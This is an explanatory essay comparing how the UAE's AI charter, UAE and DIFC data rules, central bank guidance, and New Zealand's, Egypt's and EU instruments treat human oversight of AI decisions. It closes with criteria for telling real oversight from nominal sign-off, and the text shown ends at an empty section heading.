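# Human oversight in the UAE's AI charter and other national AI charters, and what makes such oversight meaningful

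## What the UAE charter says about human oversight

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning a person, called an overseer, to monitor an AI system and intervene when its operation or output threatens harm. Banks, insurers, employers and public bodies now use AI systems to make or prepare decisions about people. These systems make mistakes, some of which a person could catch, so governments have written human oversight into AI charters and laws. Most writers on the subject call oversight "meaningful" or "effective" when it makes harm less likely or less severe, which involving a human does not guarantee.

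The government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) gave its view in *The UAE Charter for the Development & Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The cabinet approved the charter in June 2024, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches AI Charter*. The Office of Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy, and Remote Work Applications adopted it on 30 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted AI Office Charter for Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The charter is about four pages long and has twelve principles, few of them longer than two sentences.

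Principle 6 of the charter covers human oversight in a single sentence. It opens with "the irreplaceable value of human judgment and human oversight over AI". The rest links this to ethical values and social standards, and to correcting any errors or biases that arise. The UAE Government's web portal carried the same wording on a page dated 30 June 2026.

### The basic terms, in one loan application

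Suppose a driver in Sharjah applies to a bank for a car loan, and an AI model scores the application. If the model recommends a refusal but nothing happens until a credit officer acts on it, there is a human in the loop. If the model approves and refuses applications by itself while the officer watches the results on a screen and can step in, there is a human on the loop. The officer overrides the model by rejecting its recommendation and granting the loan, or by reversing a refusal that has already gone out.

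Suppose the officer sees a high risk score and never opens the payslips. This could be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. Automation bias is one cause of nominal sign-off, a human approval that exists on paper but does not change what the system would have done alone. An officer with 300 files a day and no time for payslips will produce the same approvals, and so will one whose manager discourages overrides. Knowing that the bank has a human in the loop doesn't help an outsider rule out nominal sign-off, because the term covers the person's place in the process but not whether they examine the evidence.

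### The sentence taken apart

The charter calls the value of human judgment and oversight "irreplaceable", which is weaker than requiring a person to make every decision. On a strong reading, a bank could never let its model refuse a loan alone, because the refusal would lack human judgment, which has no substitute. A weaker reading would let the model decide, provided the bank kept credit officers who could still assess applicants themselves after years of accepting the model's scores. The weaker reading seems more likely, because the charter promotes AI innovation throughout and contains no ban on automated decisions. On either reading, a bank that dismissed its last credit officer when the model went live would be in breach.

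The phrase about ethical values and social standards is grammatically ambiguous, because it could describe either the charter or the oversight. If it describes the oversight, the overseer has to do more than check accuracy. A model may predict default quite well partly by using the district where the applicant lives. An officer who checks only whether such predictions come true would let the refusal stand, while an officer who applies ethical values might have to override it. The bank would need written standards for this, because otherwise two officers with different consciences will treat the same driver differently.

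The stated purpose of oversight, correcting errors and biases, is the most demanding part of the sentence and the most useful to anyone who must set up oversight. The officer cannot correct an error without noticing it, so the bank has to provide something to compare with the score. The officer also needs the power to override the score. An approval that never changes an outcome corrects no errors, so nominal sign-off does not serve this purpose, however strongly one reads "irreplaceable".

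Finding errors and finding biases also take different work. A reviewer can spot a wrong refusal in a single file, when the payslips contradict the score, but can rarely spot bias that way. If the model refuses women more often than men with the same income and history, each refusal may look reasonable by itself, and somebody has to compare outcomes over thousands of applications to find the pattern. An organisation whose overseers all review one case at a time will therefore miss most biases, even if it catches the errors.

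The charter does not require errors to be corrected before they cause harm. A bank that let its model refuse people all year and reversed the wrong refusals after complaints would arguably have complied.

A good deal is missing from the sentence:

- Which systems it covers. The charter applies to all sectors, as Digital Policy Alert records, but contains no line between a lending model and a spelling checker.
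- Who oversees. The developer, the bank, an outside auditor and a regulator are all candidates.
- When. An overseer might act before the refusal goes out, while the model is running, or only after a complaint.
- With what powers. The officer might be able to override a decision, pause the model, or merely write a report.
- By which ethical standards. There is no reference to a code, and "social standards" could mean several things in a country with many nationalities.
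- What follows a breach.

The European Union's AI Act, a binding law, goes much further on most of these points. An organisation in the UAE has to look for answers in the charter's other principles and then in other instruments.

### What the other principles add

In Principle 2, on safety, the UAE Government encourages organisations to modify or remove systems that pose risks. This is the closest the charter comes to a power to intervene. A bank needs to be able to change or remove a whole system as well as override individual outputs. If an officer overrides the same kind of refusal forty times in a week, the model has a fault, and somebody should be able to change it or switch it off. But the Government only encourages these steps, and the principle sets no level of risk at which removal becomes a duty.

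KPMG's *The Future of AI Governance*, a commentary on all twelve of the charter's principles, infers from the safety principle a need for clear override mechanisms, fallback arrangements, monitoring and a human in the loop. This is sensible engineering advice, but none of it is in the charter. KPMG also maps each principle onto its own governance framework, so the commentary is better evidence of what a consultancy recommends than of what the government requires.

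Principle 5, on transparency, concerns a clear understanding of how systems operate and make decisions, with the stated aim of promoting trust, responsibility and accountability. Transparency also matters for oversight, because a credit officer who doesn't know why the model refused an applicant can only guess whether to override it. Principle 7, on governance and accountability, implies that somebody must answer for the outcome but doesn't identify who. Principle 12 stresses compliance with international treaties and local laws. It may matter more legally than principle 6, because it points organisations to rules that already bind them.

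### A guiding framework

In the charter's introduction, the UAE Government calls it a "guiding framework" to protect the rights of the UAE community. The verbs used for the country's actions ("aims", "seeks" and "encourages") fit that status. Zil Rehman, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *UAE launches AI charter with focus on human wellbeing*, pointed out that the charter does not explain any enforcement mechanism or penalties, and said he expected further developments. He advised businesses to work out which principles apply to their activities and put them into practice.

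A company that ignored principle 6 would break a stated government policy, but no rule in the charter would expose it to a fine. On its portal, the UAE Government lists five expected outcomes, including investment, better public services and a higher place in global rankings. The list does not include fewer wrong decisions or more corrected ones, which would have been the natural outcomes to list for principle 6.

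The policy papers published before and after the charter do little to fill its gaps. The UAE Government's *AI Ethics Principles & Guidelines* (2022) sets out eight principles, including fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability. None is titled human oversight, and the closest, on human-centred values, concerns dignity and rights. The human oversight heading therefore seems to have been added in 2024. The UAE Government's *UAE Position on AI Policy* (2024) followed two months after the charter and was presented as an extension of it. It calls for "checkpoints within AI tools" so that governments can verify compliance with ethical standards and hold violators to account. Such checkpoints would help a state inspect a product, but would not help the credit officer with the file in front of her.

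### The federal data protection law

The UAE Government's *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (2021), in force since 2 January 2022, sets binding rules. It predates the charter and covers AI as a form of automated processing of personal data. Article 18 gives a person the right to object to decisions that result from such processing, particularly those with legal or adverse effects. The right does not apply if a contract between the person and the organisation provides for the automated processing, another law requires it, or the person consented beforehand.

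The fourth paragraph of Article 18 is the closest thing in federal law to principle 6. The controller, the organisation that decides how and why it processes the data, must "include the human element" in reviewing an automated decision when the person asks. If a retailer's screening software rejects a job applicant, for example, she can ask for a review, and a human must take part in it. As worded, this holds even where an exception has removed her right to object, because the exceptions refer only to the objection. This matters because consent is one of the exceptions, and an organisation can easily put consent to automated processing into its standard terms.

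How much she gains is less clear. Article 18 sets no deadline for the review and does not require the reviewer to know the subject or have the authority to reverse the result. Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making*, a law firm's guide, paraphrases the duty as incorporating "an element of human review", and the article's wording requires little more than that. A clerk who reopened the file, saw the same score and confirmed the rejection would arguably satisfy the duty.

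She also has to know that software rejected her. Article 13 lets her obtain information about decisions made through automated processing, free of charge, but only if she requests it. Before processing starts, the controller has to tell her only the purposes, the recipients of the data and the safeguards for transfers abroad. People who don't suspect that a decision was automated will not ask for a human to review it.

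Two provisions make the law stronger than it first looks. Its definition of automated processing includes systems that run "partially with limited human supervision and intervention". That seems to cover a process in which someone only clicks "confirm" on each rejection, so a retailer could not easily use such a step to avoid Article 18. Article 21 also requires an organisation to carry out an impact assessment before it starts any systematic automated assessment of people that has legal or serious consequences. The impact assessment must include measures to reduce the risks, and the controller must review it regularly. Human oversight would be an obvious measure to include, though the article does not mention it.

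The exclusions in Article 2 are wide. The law does not apply to government bodies that control or process personal data, to data held by security and judicial authorities, or to companies in free zones that have their own data protection laws. The state wrote principle 6 and plans to use AI agents (systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions with little human prompting), but this law does not require it to offer anyone a human review. The law also excludes banking and credit data where other legislation governs them, so it is uncertain whether the driver in Sharjah could rely on Article 18.

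The law left the list of violations and the penalties to a cabinet decision, and much of the detail to executive regulations, so enforcement depends on both. Organisations have six months from the issue of those regulations to comply.

### Dubai's financial centre

The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a free zone with its own law, regulates personal data in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems through its Regulation 10. The regulation has applied since 1 September 2023 and was among the first legal provisions in the UAE to mention AI, according to Clyde & Co's *DIFC enacts landmark regulation for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems* (2023). It assigns responsibility more clearly than the charter does. It defines the deployer as whoever has authority over the system or benefits from it, and treats the deployer as the controller. An operator runs the system on the deployer's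 behalf.

The regulation, whose text is in AGORA's *DIFC Data Protection Regulations, Regulation 10* (2023), is also unusual in requiring algorithms that make the system seek human intervention when its processing may have an unfair or discriminatory effect, or when criminal justice authorities need access to personal data. Deployers and operators must be able to show any affected party evidence of these algorithms. In the loan case, the model would decide routine applications and pass doubtful ones to an officer.

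This saves the officer's time for the files that need it, but it catches only the unfairness that the developers designed the system to detect. If the model has a bias that nobody thought to test for, the system does not flag the file and the officer never sees it. A bank would still need someone to check a sample of the unflagged decisions.

People affected can also file a complaint challenging the outcome. Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* (2024) lists a right under DIFC law to request human review, and a qualified right not to be subject to decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The word "solely" leaves a gap that the federal definition does not, because a firm could argue that even a nominal human sign-off takes a decision outside this qualified right.

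Regulation 10 is strictest about a category of high-risk processing. Nobody may use a system for it, or offer one commercially, unless four conditions hold together:

1. The data protection commissioner has established audit and certification requirements for such systems.
2. The system meets them.
3. It processes personal data solely for purposes that humans defined or approved.
4. The deployer or operator has appointed an Autonomous Systems Officer, with a status and tasks like those of a data protection officer.

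Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in the DIFC* (2026) joins the items in this list with "or", but the regulation uses "and". Mayer Brown also reported in January 2026 that the certification requirements were still to come. If so, a literal reading of the regulation would have barred every system from high-risk processing at that date, however good its human oversight.

The Autonomous Systems Officer comes closest to a named overseer in these instruments, but the role is limited to compliance. It covers impact assessments, risk reviews with management and recommendations, and does not involve reviewing individual decisions. In 2026 the DIFC consulted on amendments, with comments due by 18 July. According to Hadef & Partners (2026), the proposals would require the officer to have technical and organisational expertise beyond that of a data protection officer. Firms whose risk is too low to require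 an officer would still have to allocate responsibility for oversight internally. This second change would establish who is responsible for oversight in many more organisations, at least in job descriptions.

### The central bank's guidance

For the driver in Sharjah, the most relevant document is a guidance note that the Central Bank of the UAE issued on 11 February 2026 for the financial institutions it licenses, including insurers. The bank's announcement lists "effective human oversight" among the core principles (CBUAE, 2026). According to Pinsent Masons' *UAE Central Bank publishes responsible AI guidance for financial sector*, the note distinguishes a human in the loop, who has full authority to approve or reject what the AI recommends, from a human on the loop, who monitors routine automated work and can intervene. In a third model, human out of the loop, no human is directly involved.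 The central bank would confine this model to "low-risk, non-material processes with appropriate controls in place".

The choice among the three depends on the risk to the consumer. Unlike the charter, the note distinguishes between systems, by defining a "high-impact decision" as one in which an institution's use of AI materially affects a customer's access to financial products or services. Axxion's *The CBUAE AI Guidance Note* (2026) quotes the definition, which gives a loan application and an insurance claim as examples. Hadef & Partners' briefing on the note (2026) concludes that fully automated credit or insurance decisions with no possibility of human intervention are unlikely to meet the central bank's expectations. Customers should be able to request human review and challenge the result, and institutions should consider letting them opt out of AI decisions where the stakes are high.

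Under the note, institutions should also test for biases that a case-by-case reviewer would miss, at least once a year and after any material change to a model. Boards and senior management are accountable for the outcomes, and Hadef & Partners add that risk, compliance and audit staff should understand the technology well enough to challenge it. Axxion quotes a passage under which institutions should always keep the "clear and immediate ability, with human intervention, to cease use" of an AI system. This turns the charter's encouragement to remove risky systems into something an inspector could check, by confirming that there is a switch and a person with the authority to use it.

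None of this is legally binding. Nor is the AI chapter of the earlier guidelines on new technologies, which the country's financial regulators issued jointly in November 2021. In the copy from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial free zone, the general principles bind institutions, but the chapters on particular technologies are guidance. Axxion argues that insurers could still be penalised for not following the 2026 note, because the central bank could treat this as a breach of the governance duties in insurance law, under which fines can reach AED 100 million. The company manages motor claims for insurers and advertises its own compliance, so it has a reason to make the risk sound large. The weaker claim that supervisors will measure banks and insurers against the note seems safe, and the law firms share it.

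It is harder to tell how much oversight would satisfy the note in a given loan decision. Al Tamimi's *AI in Insurance* (2026) calls for "meaningful human involvement" in high-impact decisions, with clear routes for escalation and review, and Hadef & Partners also refer to meaningful oversight. Neither firm provides a test a bank could use to show that its credit officer did more than click to approve a decision.

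## What other national charters and laws require

Other governments have filled the gaps in the UAE sentence to very different degrees. Six questions make their texts easier to compare, and a reader can put them to any clause on human oversight:

1. Which systems does it cover?
2. Who oversees them?
3. When does the overseer act: before an output takes effect, while the system runs, or after somebody complains?
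4. With what powers?
5. On what evidence, besides the output itself?
6. With what consequence if the oversight fails?

The answers only work together, since a credit officer needs both evidence and the power to act on it. Who oversees matters for accountability as well as for catching errors, because whoever has the job has to explain what went wrong. *Better together*, Corrêa's review of the literature on oversight and fairness, includes the argument that oversight creates accountability by giving the work to natural persons.

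The table applies the questions to the UAE Government's principle 6 and to three other texts. The New Zealand government's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* (2020) is a voluntary commitment that government agencies sign. The National Council for AI's *Egyptian Charter for Responsible AI* (2023) addresses everyone who develops, manages or uses AI in Egypt. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers how providers (the organisations that build or sell AI systems) must design those systems for oversight, and Article 26 covers the duties of deployers (the organisations that use them).

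| Question | UAE charter, principle 6 | New Zealand's charter | Egypt's charter | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which systems | All AI | Government algorithms, according to a risk rating | All AI systems | High-risk systems |
| Who oversees | No answer | A contact person for inquiries, but no overseer | People whom the system's owner chooses | People with competence, training, authority and support |
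| When | No answer | After a decision, if someone challenges it | No answer beyond "always" | While the system is in use; for remote biometric identification, before any action |
| Powers | To correct errors and biases | No answer | To modify, stop or retire the system | To disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system |
| Evidence | No answer | Explanations for the public, nothing specific for overseers | Plain information for the person affected, nothing specific for overseers | The system's capacities and limits, and tools for interpreting its output |
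| Consequence | None of its own | None of its own | None of its own | Suspension of a risky system, reports to authorities, penalties |

### New Zealand's promises and the review of them

Of the three charters, New Zealand's is the most detailed about which systems it covers. Agencies rate their algorithms by how likely unintended harm is and how widespread or serious it would be. They must apply the charter to algorithms rated high-risk, should apply it to those rated moderate, and could apply it to those rated low. The charter does not give a technical definition of an algorithm, on the grounds that a very simple one can do as much harm as a complex one.

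Under the human oversight commitment, an agency nominates a point of contact for public inquiries about its algorithms, provides a channel for challenging or appealing decisions that algorithms informed, and clearly explains the role of humans in those decisions. None of this requires a person to look at a decision before it takes effect. An agency that stopped benefit payments automatically could keep all three promises by publishing a page explaining that humans have no role in the decision, giving a phone number, and hearing appeals. This kind of oversight starts only when a citizen notices an error and contests it. Agencies also agree elsewhere in the charter to have their algorithms peer reviewed regularly and to identify and manage bias, which fills part of the gap.

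The New Zealand government's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year 1 Review* (2021), by the consultancy Taylor Fry, drew on interviews, questionnaires and documents. By the time of the review, 27 agencies had signed the charter, including more than half of the government's departments. Support was almost universal, but most agencies were still far from full compliance, and many couldn't tell what would count as compliance. Their most substantial work had been listing algorithms and rating their risks.

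Human oversight was better in practice than the charter's wording suggests. Few agencies made extensive use of algorithms that decide without human input, and those that did used them mainly for positive or opt-in outcomes. Some agencies had put people in or on the loop, and some ran human checks in two steps. Some had also chosen a simpler, less accurate model to meet the oversight commitment, accepting more errors from the model in the hope that people would catch more of them. Taylor Fry did not establish whether people caught more errors, because its terms of reference excluded evaluating outcomes.

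The risk rating drew sharper criticism. Agencies rate their own algorithms, and some told the reviewers that this made the rating easy to game. Some also suspected that another agency had underestimated the risk of a key algorithm. This is a serious weakness because an agency that rates an algorithm's risk too low also exempts itself from applying the oversight commitments to it. The experts added that human oversight does not solve every problem, given the research on complacency and overreliance, and that New Zealanders had very little individual recourse against decisions informed by an algorithm. Suggested remedies included an oversight body and non-binding audits modelled on the five-yearly audits of public record keeping.

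The New Zealand government's response to the review, the *Charter implementation plan*, puts oversight and governance last of three phases. *The Algorithm Charter has yet to develop into the world-class framework*, a self-published analysis, sorts the review's actionable points into seven groups and counts two as complete: a toolkit for assessing risks, released in December 2023, and a community of practice. It found no public sign that the government had considered an oversight body. After two years, no agency had published an assessment made with the toolkit. A search of each signatory's website in December 2025 found only one agency-wide list of algorithms, at the Ministry of Justice.

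One person's web searches can miss things, and some agencies do describe their own arrangements. Inland Revenue, the tax department, does so in its *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand*, which mentions a governance programme that includes the charter's commitments. Still, assessments the public never sees can do little to build public confidence, which is the charter's purpose.

### Canada's directive

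The same analysis compares New Zealand's charter with the Canadian government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which also applies to the public sector. Canada requires human oversight too, but accepts that lower-impact algorithms may not need direct human involvement, so reviewers can focus on the decisions that could do the most damage. The directive also sets out which levels of impact call for peer review and who is qualified to do it, requiring more expertise as the potential impact rises. It also outlines what counts as a sufficient explanation of a decision.

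Canadian departments must publish their algorithmic impact assessments on the government's open data portal, so outsiders can at least check whether an assessment exists, which most New Zealanders cannot do. Canada has also kept the directive up to date, completing four reviews while New Zealand carried out one. Taylor Fry suggested the Canadian impact assessment as a possible guide for a better risk tool.

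### Egypt's "Final Human Determination"

Egypt's charter is the only one of the three that sets out a power over the AI system itself. Under the heading "Final Human Determination", humans have the final say over decisions and can modify, stop or retire a system if they think it necessary. The system's owner must decide which individuals have that power. A bank in Cairo that could not name the person allowed to switch off its lending model would be out of line with the charter, and anyone could find this out by asking the bank.

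However, the power covers the system as a whole, and it is less clear whether anyone must be able to intervene in a single applicant's case. Under another guideline, people adversely affected by an AI system should be able to challenge its outcome, using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. Ultimate responsibility must also lie with natural or legal persons, and AI systems should not have legal personality, so the bank cannot shift responsibility to the model.

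Egypt's National Council for AI adopted its charter on 19 April 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Egyptian Charter for Responsible Artificial Intelligence, including design requirements*. The council described the charter as a "soft launch" to help citizens expect and demand the best from AI, and as a signal to investors and to the bodies that rank countries on AI readiness.

Egypt's charter says the communications ministry should commission and supervise government AI projects to ensure that they comply, and report on them periodically to the council. For other systems, the charter leaves checks to certification schemes or similar rules from the regulators in each field. It does not require anyone to publish the results, so outsiders have little evidence for judging compliance.

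The council's "soft launch" seems to have been a first step, because more detailed documents followed. Egypt published national guidelines for the public and private sectors on 14 March 2026, according to CADE's *Egypt publishes national guidelines for trustworthy and responsible AI*. Middle East AI News' *Egypt publishes AI governance framework & GenAI guidelines* describes an accompanying governance framework that defines risk tiers and should support a future AI law.

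### The five abilities in Article 14

The EU's rules apply to high-risk systems, which carry extra duties because their use can seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists systems for hiring, credit scoring and medicine as examples. If the driver from Sharjah had applied for the loan in Milan, the EU AI Act would cover the bank's model.

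The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended to 27 July 2026, requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the EU AI Act's other requirements. It supplements those requirements, so a provider can't sell a carelessly built model and rely on a human overseer, such as a credit officer, to catch its mistakes. The provider builds some oversight measures into the system and identifies others for the deployer to carry out.

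The provider must supply the system in such a way that the overseer can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

1. understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and address anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance
2. remain aware of a possible tendency towards automation bias
3. interpret the output correctly
4. decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
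5. intervene in the system's operation, or halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

For the officer in Milan, understanding the model might mean knowing that it was trained mostly on data from salaried applicants and does badly with the self-employed. To monitor it, she would also need figures across many applications, so that she could see, for instance, that approvals from one district had halved in a week.

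Interpreting the output can be difficult. A loan applicant's score of 70 could mean a 70% chance of repaying or a rank above 70% of other applicants. In a year when many borrowers default, an applicant could rank well and still be a poor risk.

The power to override is broad enough that the officer can assess the applicant from the payslips without using the model. For the stop button, the bank has to work out what a safe state would be. Halting a lending model is safe if new applications then wait for a member of staff, but not if the bank's website automatically refuses applications that have no score.

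The requirement on automation bias is the weakest on the list. The provider only has to enable the officer to remain aware of the bias, not to resist it, so a line of warning text on the screen might be enough. The provider may also have no control over the cause of the bias, since the bank that bought the software decides whether she gets 300 files a day.

Some of these abilities are much easier to test than others. An inspector can try the stop button on a test copy in a minute, but would have to interview the officer to find out whether she understands the model's limits. Checking whether she still allows for automation bias after hours of work would take something close to an experiment. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes the same range for compliance testing in general, from simple checklists to resource-intensive studies of whether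 oversight is effective.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a human in the loop, who approves each decision. A bank could instead keep its credit officer on the loop, where she monitors the system and intervenes when needed, provided that she has the five abilities the article lists.

Remote biometric identification is the exception. These systems recognise people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a venue's cameras matched a visitor to a list of banned people, a guard could not turn the visitor away because of the alert alone, or because one colleague agreed with it. Separate checks matter because a second checker who already knows the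 first one's answer has less reason to look hard.

The rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border forces are obvious users of these systems, and a false match can do more harm when they act on it than when a venue does.

Article 26 still provides some protection when police search recorded material. They generally have to request authorisation from a court or an administrative authority, within 48 hours at the latest, to search for a particular suspect or convicted person. They also may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based "solely" on the system's output, though that word leaves the same gap as in the DIFC's law.

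### What the deployer has to provide

The European Commission's *Article 26* covers the conditions under which the overseer works, which Article 14 cannot. Deployers must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". For the credit officer, authority means she can grant the loan against the model's recommendation without asking permission each time. Support could plausibly include enough time to open the payslips, although the article doesn't specify a number of hours or files. Deployers are free to organise their own staff and resources, so two banks could comply in different ways.

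Several other duties in the article support her work:

- The deployer must use the system according to the provider's instructions and monitor its operation.
- If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority.
- It must report serious incidents immediately.
- It must keep the system's automatic logs, where it controls them, for at least six months in most cases.
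- It must tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

The duty to suspend goes further than the UAE charter, which only encourages the removal of risky systems. The duty to tell people about the system avoids a weakness in the UAE's data protection law, which leaves people to ask for that information themselves.

Under the AI Act, a financial institution can fulfil the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. Those rules may therefore have more influence than the AI Act on how closely the bank in Milan monitors its model.

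The logs are limited evidence of oversight because they record what the system generates automatically. They would show that the officer confirmed a refusal at 14:07, but not necessarily whether she read anything first. Many organisations may not have even that much evidence. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from a professional association for privacy staff, describes teams that treat an organisational chart as proof that they have met the duty to assign oversight. A chart can show who has the job, but not whether that person is competent or has any authority over the system. Practitioners in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* stressed that overseers need enough "AI literacy, training and authority" to notice when something is wrong, and that oversight alone cannot manage every risk.

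### Dates, standards and guidance

None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start for many systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services
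- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems that come under EU product safety law, such as those in medical devices.

*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms the December 2027 date. The wording of the deployer's duty to assign competent overseers stayed the same after the change, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

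The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give the official reasons. The technical standards meant to help providers comply were late, as were the national arrangements for governance and for assessing whether systems conform, and these delays had made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers expected.

The Omnibus also weakened a separate duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, and now have to take measures to support its development. Deployers of high-risk systems will still have to choose overseers with the necessary training once Article 26 applies. Until then, the AI Act requires a bank only to support, rather than ensure, AI literacy, even for the officer who reviews its refusals.

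In October 2025, two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC (2025), agreed on exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the fourth quarter of 2026. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The German standards institute, DIN, published the draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, on 7 August 2026 and invited comments until 7 October. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists the series to which the draft belongs. Expecting a final version by the end of the year looks optimistic unless the comments are few and easy to settle.

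The draft contains terminology, requirements and guidance for any sector, but DIN says it is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it suits Article 14 better than Article 26. A bank that buys its lending model will probably learn more from the standard about what to expect of the software than about how many files an officer can properly review in a day.

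National authorities have begun to issue their own guidance. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has a guideline on human oversight that goes through Article 14 of the EU AI Act paragraph by paragraph, including the rule on biometric identification.

### Short principles or detailed rules

Governments can adopt short principles quickly. Most signatories to New Zealand's charter joined at its launch in July 2020, and many had listed their algorithms and assessed the risks by the end of 2021. The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its oversight duties will start more than three years later. This comparison somewhat overstates New Zealand's speed, since an agency could sign the charter without changing anything that day. Still, some agencies reported that signing gave their data teams the standing to raise concerns early, and some began to ask suppliers harder questions about how their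 models work.

A short text also leaves room for sector rules. In February 2026, 20 months after the cabinet approved the charter, the UAE's central bank published non-binding guidance that describes human oversight of credit decisions. EU banks have until December 2027 to comply with the AI Act's oversight requirements for such decisions. The charter may have had little influence on the UAE guidance, because the country's financial regulators had already covered AI in their 2021 guidelines.

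Flexibility is harder to assess. New Zealand's charter covers algorithms broadly, so it does not go out of date whenever the technology changes, but this breadth also left many agencies unsure what to count as an algorithm. No agency told the reviewers, Taylor Fry, that the charter stifled innovation. The reviewers attributed this partly to how little most agencies had implemented so far.

The main objection to short principles is that nobody can test compliance with them. In New Zealand, for example, agencies were willing to comply but could not tell what would satisfy the commitments. One expert in the review criticised both the vague wording and the lack of accountability. Another problem with voluntary charters is that an organisation with a lot to fix can stay out. At least one sophisticated user of algorithms declined to sign because it feared it could not find the resources to comply.

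A rule can be tested when it requires something an outsider can observe, and that can take very few words. The two-person rule for biometric matches does this in one sentence, as do Egypt's requirement that a system's owner decide who can stop it and Canada's requirement that departments publish their impact assessments. Adding all three to the UAE charter would barely lengthen it. Longer rules are not necessarily easier to test. "Necessary support" in Article 26 is nearly as hard to test as "irreplaceable value" in the UAE charter, and the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" lets providers argue over each of the five abilities.

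## How to tell real oversight from nominal sign-off

A bank can name a credit officer as overseer, fit a stop button and log every approval, and the officer may still have no effect. To tell whether the oversight is real, an assessor has to know what a person needs in order to prevent harm. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines an overseer as effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

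One account of oversight starts from the claim that its main objective is to reduce risk. A credit officer can reliably prevent a wrong refusal only if an action open to her would prevent it, and she knows the refusal is wrong, knows what to do about it, can carry the action through, and wants to.

### Causal power

An overseer has causal power if she can "establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world", which here means the system or its effects. How much power she needs depends on the setting. Someone watching a factory robot may need a stop button. Someone overseeing software that ranks university applicants might only need to be able to disregard the ranking and report problems to the provider.

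An overseer without causal power can only watch the harm happen. Sterz and colleagues also warn of "pseudo-options", which seem to do something but make no relevant difference, such as pressing a broken stop button or taking an action that the workplace ignores by default. If a manager routinely reinstates every refusal the officer overrides, the officer has a pseudo-option. An option can also be real but unattractive. If each override takes the officer half an hour of paperwork, she has causal power, and the bank has to look at her workload and incentives instead.

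The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes cases of failed oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). One concerns the algorithm that England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used to standardise grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

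An assessor can test causal power by taking ten recent overrides and checking whether each applicant got the loan. If there are no overrides, the officer can try one on a test file.

### Epistemic access

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the decision situation. The overseer needs to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how she can intervene and which intervention would work best. She may also need to know something about social or cultural norms. She doesn't need perfect knowledge, only enough to reduce the risk.

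Without this knowledge, an officer with the power to override is as likely to do damage as to prevent it, because they may reverse sound refusals and confirm bad ones. Sterz and colleagues point out that understanding a system's input can matter as much as understanding its output, although Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions only the output. An officer who doesn't know that the model took an applicant's income from a two-year-old record can interpret the score correctly and still miss the mistake.

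One sign of real oversight is that the officer can explain a decision without the model's score. To test this, an assessor can pick a refusal from last week, hide the model's output and ask the officer what in the file supports it. An officer who can point to payslips, for example, probably had access to the relevant facts. If she can cite only the score, she either could not see the evidence or did not look at it, and the assessor has to find out which.

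### Self-control

An overseer has self-control if she can decide on any course of action open to her and follow through. Drugs, a seizure or severe lack of sleep can take this away, and so can the job itself. Sterz and colleagues give the example of monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person cannot keep her mind from wandering. An overseer can react quickly and still have self-control. A worker who hits the stop button by reflex when a robot is about to injure someone counts as having decided to do so.

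In the fleet example, self-control depends partly on how the job is designed. A credit officer may read carefully at nine in the morning and barely read by file 280. An assessor can check for this by comparing the minutes she spends per file, the documents she opens and the overrides she makes at the start and end of her shift. A steep fall in all three suggests that her attention declined, unless the bank sends the easy files last.

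When the EDPS restates the four conditions, it replaces self-control with "agency", the ability to override the system when appropriate. Agency is closer to causal power than to self-control, so an assessor who works from the EDPS version could easily forget to ask about attention.

### Fitting intentions

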